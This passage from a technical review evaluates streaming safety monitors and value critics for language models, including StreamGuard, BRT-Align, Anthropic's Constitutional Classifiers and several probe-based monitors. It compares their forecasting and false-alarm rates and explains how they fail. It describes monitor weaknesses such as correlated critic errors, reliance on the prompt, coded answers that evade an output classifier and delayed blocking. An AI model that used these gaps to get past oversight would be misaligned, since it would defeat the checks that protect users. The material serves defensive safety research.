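A separately trained critic can monitor the steered text without having selected it, and it helps more when its errors are less correlated with the steering critic's. Suppose the two critics have equally large Gaussian errors with correlation ρ, and the steering critic scores a harmful prefix at 0.7 when its true value is 0.1. The second critic then overrates the prefix by 0.6ρ on average, so it gives a score of about 0.58 if ρ = 0.8 and about 0.22 if ρ = 0.2. An alarm set to fire below 0.5 would usually fire only in the second case.

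Critics can share errors. The critics that Bakshi and Bose trained on the same human preference labels made similar mistakes, and Shihab and Afrin's padding raised scores on critics from two developers. A useful second critic would therefore need different training data, and preferably a different model and source of labels. This conclusion comes from results on ensembles and attacks rather than from a direct test. Schirmer and colleagues, Sadhuka and colleagues, and De Negri and colleagues all tested their alarms on unsteered outputs.

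If the system responds to an alarm by discarding the output and retrying until one passes the second critic, that critic is selecting outputs too. Suppose 5% of outputs are unsafe and the second critic catches nine in ten of them without any false alarms. Retrying reduces unsafe outputs to about 0.5%, but the second critic misses every one that remains. Stopping after an alarm or sending the case to a person keeps a record of how often the first critic fails.

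### Watching the rejected candidates

A filter that keeps its own alarm from firing still provides the same information through its rejections. When the filter rejects the first token that the base model draws, the value of the unsteered output would have fallen below c at that point. The first rejection in an output therefore marks where the alarm would have fired without steering, and conformal calibration still limits how often this happens in outputs that would have been safe.

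The published figures allow a rough estimate of how good this alarm is. With α = 0.05, the filter changed 16.8% of outputs on HH-RLHF. About 84% of the base model's outputs were safe, and calibration allows changes to at most 5% of those, or 4.2% of the total. The other 12.6% must have been outputs that would have ended badly:

| Dataset | Unsafe without steering | Changed by the filter | Unsafe outputs flagged, at least |
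|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 16% | 16.8% | about 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 18.8% | about 63% |
| BeaverTails | 14% | 14.8% | about 75% |

These estimates combine separate samples and could be off by about 15 points. Even so, they contrast sharply with the filter's effect. With the filter at the same setting, 17.0% of outputs on HH-RLHF and 13.5% on BeaverTails were unsafe, about the same as without steering. The critic detected most of the unsafe outputs, but replacing the tokens it flagged usually did not change how the answer ended.

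Stopping at the first rejection might therefore have prevented far more harm than steering past it. On HH-RLHF, it would have cut completed unsafe answers from 16% to roughly 3%, but it would also have interrupted up to 5% of the safe ones. Einbinder and colleagues did not test this, and their figures do not show how much harmful text came before the first rejection.

The whole pool of candidates contains more information than a single rejection. One possible signal is the total probability that the filter removes, 1 − Z_c. In the three-token example with c = 0.92, the filter removes 95% of the probability and leaves only token C, which the critic badly overrates. A very high removal rate shows that the output depends on a few candidates, so one overrated token can do the most damage. It can also mean that the filter has just corrected a bad answer, so a high rate justifies review but does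 not prove harm.

The martingale property provides another check: the average estimated value of the next candidates, weighted by the base model's probabilities, should equal the estimate for the current prefix. If the system has just chosen a token that the critic scored at 0.95 and the next candidates average 0.40, at least one of these estimates is wrong. The first score is probably too high, because the system favors tokens with high scores. Neither signal has been tested as an alarm. Both also take extra computation, because the published program draws the other 39 candidates only after it rejects the first.

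Neither signal helps if the critic overrates a harmful answer from its first word to its last. The filter then rejects nothing, and the candidates' scores agree. To find such answers, an operator needs people or an independent test to check outputs that raised no alarm. If 0.2% of those outputs are harmful, a random sample of 1,500 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful output.

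## Monitors that forecast harm during generation

A monitor that runs during generation can be a detector, which estimates whether the text so far is harmful, or a forecaster, which estimates whether its likely continuations are harmful. Only a forecaster would react to the half-finished sentence in the bleach answer, because the text is not yet harmful.

The training labels determine which kind a monitor is, and the labels do not always match the monitor's description.

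### StreamGuard

StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React*, is the closest published test of using a value estimate as an alarm. The researchers make the training target for a prefix by sampling 16 continuations, four from each of two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 models. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard scores each completed response from 0 to 1, and the target is the average score. Other critics learn similarly from the share of completions that succeed. At the last token, the target is the label of the actual response. A language model with a small added output layer learns to predict these targets at each token. The alarm fires after two consecutive predictions above 0.5.

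The main comparison is with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learns to mark the point where a response becomes unsafe. The timing test uses 813 unsafe responses with a label on the sentence where the harm begins. An alarm counts as on time if it fires by the end of that sentence. The false-alarm test uses safe responses from XSTest, which share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones. For the 8-billion-parameter versions, the results were:

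| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms, XSTest | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Average F1 on six sets of responses | 81.9 | 80.4 |

F1 combines the share of unsafe responses caught with the share of alarms that are correct. StreamGuard caught about 24 more of the 813 unsafe responses without raising more false alarms. The advantage is less clear at smaller sizes, where the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard raised false alarms on 6.0% of the safe responses, compared with 4.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

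The improvement is hard to attribute to forecasting. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, explain that Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels also come from sampled continuations. Its developers find the earliest prefix whose continuations are mostly unsafe, then ask a language model to confirm it. The two monitors' labels therefore draw on similar information, but Qwen3Guard-Stream's mark a yes-or-no boundary, while the other monitor's give a graded risk. The monitors also use different base models and training data.

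The timing measure doesn't separate forecasting harm from detecting it after it starts, either. In 91% of the test responses, the harm begins in the first sentence, and an alarm on the last word of that sentence still counts as on time. The result shows that StreamGuard could stop most of these responses within a sentence or so, but not that it raises the alarm before the harm begins.

Changing how the targets are made shifts the balance between early alarms and false ones. Using the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average means that a single harmful continuation is enough to set the target. This change raised on-time alarms to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms on XSTest to 6.8%.

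StreamGuard's on-time alarm rate also depends on which model writes the continuations. It was 93.8% with targets based only on Llama 3 8B and 85.9% with targets based only on Qwen2.5 7B. StreamGuard estimates risk for a mixture of models, not for the model it is monitoring, so the martingale bound on false alarms does not apply to it.

The researchers sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because every unsafe response in their training data followed an unsafe prompt. StreamGuard therefore had no training examples of a safe prompt leading to an unsafe response.

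### A value learned from hidden states

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* borrows its method, BRT-Align, from control engineering. Reachability analysis works out which states of a system, such as a car or an aircraft, will lead to failure. Here the state z_t is the language model's internal activations at the latest token, and failure means offensive text. An existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, gives the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The safety margin is

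ℓ(z_t) = 0.5 − c(text up to token t)

and the value is the lowest margin from the current token to the end of the response:

V(z_t) = min ℓ(z_s), over s from t to T

A small network learns to estimate V from the activations. If the estimate is zero or less, the system predicts that the response will become offensive and can stop generation. In one version, the training target for each token is the smaller of the current margin and the next token's value, computed backwards from the end of the response. In a simpler version, the target for every token is the margin of the finished response.

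This value depends on the worst point still to come rather than on an average over continuations. The method also assumes greedy decoding, so each prompt has only one response. The exact value then can never fall as the text grows, because the minimum covers fewer remaining tokens. A response that will become offensive has a value of zero or less from its first token. If the estimate crosses zero partway through, the network has only then detected an outcome that the prompt had already determined.

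The backward-learning version first flagged unsafe responses after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the language model, and the simpler version after 10 to 29. The paper describes this as a warning 7 to 10 tokens ahead, but the published figures measure how far into the response the first flag came, not how far ahead of the first offensive word. Its examples do include alarms before an insult.

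False alarms were common. On Llama-2-7B, the backward-learning version flagged 98% of unsafe responses but also 25% of safe ones. The simpler version flagged 96% of unsafe responses and 16% of safe ones. About 14% of this model's responses to the BeaverTails test prompts were unsafe. At that rate, about 39% of the backward-learning version's alarms would be correct, and about half of the simpler version's.

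BRT-Align also uses its value estimate to steer generation. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the system tries small random changes to the activations and applies the one with the highest estimated value. This favours changes whose value the network overestimates. Among prompts whose unsteered responses were offensive, the backward-learning version produced inoffensive responses 54% to 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 48% for RE-Control, an earlier value-based method.

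The same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the steered responses, so any harmful text it misclassified as safe counted as a success. Steered responses were also less closely related to their prompts than responses from the two rival methods. One steered response, which asks readers to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm, is harmless mainly because it makes no sense.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

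*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier screens the prompt and another scores the output at every token. Researchers write rules that define permitted and forbidden content, and language models use those rules to generate the classifiers' training examples.

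The output classifier learns to predict, from each prefix, whether the whole output will be harmful, much like the critic of Einbinder and colleagues. At first this trains something close to a value. But the system cannot take back a decision to stop, so training gradually replaces each token's score with the highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max over s ≤ t of σ(z_s)

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score and σ converts it to a probability. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Once ω is 1, a high score early in a harmless output adds to the training penalty at every later token, so the classifier learns to give high scores only when it is confident.

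In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks on an early version of the monitor, no one found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions, but this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version blocked over 95% of a new set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

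These results cover both classifiers together. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, 14% succeeded when the model had only been trained to be harmless. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Much of the protection therefore came from the input classifier, which acts before the model writes anything.

The original output classifier could not see the prompt, so attackers could ask for answers in coded language that looked harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that scores the output together with the prompt. The system also uses a linear probe on the protected model's activations, which adds almost no computation.

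Two changes to the probe's training made a large difference. The first averages its raw scores over 16 tokens, so one stray high score cannot trigger an alarm, but this adds some delay. If the raw score jumped from −4 to +4 when harm began and the threshold were 0, the average would take eight tokens to reach the threshold. In use, the system replaces this average with one that gives recent tokens more weight.

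The second change gives each token a weight in the training loss:

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

where z̄_t is the smoothed score and τ is 1. If an output has smoothed scores of −2, 0 and 4 at three tokens, their weights are about 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. For a harmful output, the probe can therefore score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. For a harmless output, the same weights heavily penalize any confident alarm.

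Cunningham and colleagues justify this with two outputs that share a harmless opening, one of which later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the opening to 0.5, which they consider wrong. As a forecast, however, 0.5 would be correct, because half the continuations are harmful. The new loss therefore trains the probe less to estimate value and more to detect harm once it is visible. This suits a product in which every alarm interrupts someone, but the probe gives less early warning.

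In the full system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries without blocking them, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of traffic. The researchers contrast this with the 0.38% reported by Sharma and colleagues, but the researchers' own version of that earlier system refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is much smaller.

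Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores matched the larger classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier caught more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. All three were trained on similar data, so monitors that use different information from the model can share fewer errors even without new training data.

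### AERIC, ForeSight and Kelp

These three monitors also read the protected model's activations, but they try to predict different things.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the earliest forecast in *ForeSight*, using the activations just after the first token to predict whether the whole response will be harmful. They train a linear classifier for each layer of the model and keep the activations it relies on most. They then group activations that behave alike, which in one case reduces 92,160 numbers to 648, and train a small network on the result.

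ForeSight's F1 score, apparently averaged over the safe and harmful classes, ranged from 64 to 79 on five sets of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and from 72 to 83 with Qwen3-8B. The highest score is based on very little evidence. The published figures fit a test set of 94 responses in which ForeSight flagged the only harmful response and one safe one.

When the researchers trained ForeSight on one set of prompts and tested it on the other four, its average F1 ranged from 42 to 59 for Llama and from 59 to 72 for Qwen3. When harm is rare, a classifier that labels every response safe can score nearly 50 on this scale. ForeSight also gives only one estimate per response, so it can miss harm that depends on random choices later in generation.

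*AERIC* (2026) looks a short distance ahead. Its first component learns to give a high score if harm will begin within a fixed number of tokens. The second looks for signs of a safe or supportive answer, and the third compares the response with safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. The monitor computes

score = hazard − α · support + β · drift

and smooths the result over recent tokens. In speed tests, it slowed generation by only 2.3%, compared with 79% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

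On Harmful Advice, a set of answers whose harm is often subtle, AERIC had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.822 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The hazard component, which does the forecasting, reached only 0.687 on its own. Adding the support component raised this to 0.843, so most of the improvement came from recognizing safe answers. These figures use the score at the end of each response, so they measure detection rather than early warning.

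A separate test measured how soon each monitor raised an alarm as Qwen3-8B answered harmful requests from HarmBench. AERIC had fired on 57.5% of prompts by token 8 and 64.4% by token 64, compared with 10.6% by token 64 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. AERIC withheld an average of 33 tokens per answer, but this figure counts the tokens after an alarm, not those between the alarm and the harm.

The test doesn't show which monitor was right, because all the prompts were harmful and the results don't separate harmful answers from refusals, so an alarm on a refusal would count in AERIC's favour. The researchers chose AERIC's threshold to allow alarms on at most 10% of safe responses, but they used different data to choose it.

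*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tracks risk as evidence builds up, using a small memory that it updates at each token. It learns from labels for whole responses. Training treats the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. In between, penalties discourage frequent changes in the risk score and any decrease in it.

This fits a response that starts harmlessly and then turns harmful, but it is a poor model of value. In the bleach answer, the risk should rise and then fall. The training also discourages alarms in the first ten tokens, when ForeSight makes its only prediction, even if the opening makes the outcome obvious.

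Some constraint of this kind seems necessary. Without it, Kelp's F1 on responses to WildGuard prompts was 0.84 when only the final score counted, but 0.51 when a high score at any token could trigger an alarm. With the constraint, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.83. A monitor that learns mainly from how responses end can be unreliable earlier in the response, even if its final scores are accurate. In a separate test, replacing every response that Kelp flagged with a refusal cut harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%, with only a slight loss of helpfulness.

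### Monitors that ignore the answer

A monitor that bases its forecasts mostly on the prompt can still do well on ordinary accuracy tests, and the published results for Einbinder and colleagues' critic do not rule out that it works this way.

Lenin and colleagues tested for the problem with matched pairs, each consisting of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. A pair counts as correct only if the monitor classifies both answers correctly. A monitor that ignored the answers would score 0%, because it would give both the same rating, and random guessing on each answer would score 25%. Their first monitor scored 13.9%.

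This result is due to the training data, in which 97.8% of the 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the monitor was rarely trained on responses that changed from safe to harmful. It often flagged the start of an answer, even when the answer was a refusal.

To correct this, the researchers created 106,043 new responses based on the monitor's mistakes. About half of the unsafe responses turned harmful partway through, and a label marked where. They trained a copy of the monitor on the new responses and averaged its weights with the original's. Average F1 on six sets of responses rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%.

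The final rule fires when one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. The single-token condition lets it catch very short harmful answers, which a rule that requires a long run of high scores would miss.

The matched-pair result raises the concern that other monitors may be responding mostly to the prompt. About 89% of the HarmBench alarms that AERIC raised by token 64 came by token 8, which could mean that it detects danger quickly or that it relies mostly on the prompt. ForeSight's results ease this concern somewhat, because its classifier was less accurate with the prompt alone than with the prompt and the first token.

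Hiding the prompt from the monitor would prevent this shortcut, but it would make the monitor vulnerable to coded answers again, the problem that led Anthropic to include the prompt. It is better to train and test the monitor on different answers to the same prompt.

A monitor can also rank responses in the wrong order. In tests of AERIC, a general safety classifier called ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.37 (chance is 0.5) on Harmful Advice, so it tended to give safe answers higher harm scores than harmful ones. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because the monitor would still tend to flag a larger share of safe answers than of harmful ones.

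### Falling values and rising harm scores

A falling value and a rising harm score can trigger the same kind of alarm, but only the first is a forecast. The training targets separate them:

| Monitor | Training target | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | Average harm of sampled continuations | Value for a mixture of models, with the sign reversed |
| BRT-Align | Worst offensiveness still to come | Worst-case value |
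| Constitutional Classifiers | Label of the whole output | Roughly value at first, later the highest score so far |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ probe | Label of the whole exchange, mostly at high-scoring tokens | Visible harm |
| ForeSight | Label of the whole response | Value, estimated once |
| AERIC | Harm about to begin, plus two other signals | Partly a short-range forecast |
| Kelp | Harmless start, then the response's label | Harm that rarely falls |
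| HaloGuard 2.0 | Harm from the point where it begins | Visible harm |

StreamGuard and BRT-Align provide the most direct evidence about alarms based on a changing value estimate. Both raise an alarm when the estimate reaches a fixed threshold, so neither tests whether a sudden drop is a useful warning on its own.

False-alarm rates are hard to compare because the monitors were tested on different text. XSTest responses are deliberately difficult, unlike most real traffic. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 95% of those. Among 100,000 responses, it catches 95 harmful ones. It also interrupts about 4,500 safe ones if its false-alarm rate is 4.5%, or about 50 if the rate is 0.05%.

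Early warning is useful only if the system acts on it promptly. During the attacks on Anthropic's first system, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the text, so a monitor that fired ten tokens early would have made little difference.

### Monitoring agents step by step

Tests of these monitors use written responses rather than agents' actions. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, covers tool calls only when they appear as text in the response. Forecasting may matter less for a single command than for an answer on a user's screen, because the command does nothing until the agent runs it. A detector can check the whole command before then if the system waits for the result.

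Forecasting matters more when an agent acts over several steps. Copying a customer database into a temporary folder may be harmless, but it makes a later leak more likely. Checking each action separately can miss this risk, and in the agent tests of Zhao and colleagues, violations still occurred after individual actions had passed a check. *E-valuator* suits such cases better because it combines the scores from every step so far. But it limits false alarms on successful runs, and an agent can complete its task while doing harm.

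StreamGuard's targets would extend naturally to agents. A developer could continue a task several times from each step and record how often those continuations end in harm. For a 30-step task with 16 continuations per step, one training example would require 480 partial runs, each in a sandbox that the developer can restore to the state at the step where the run begins.
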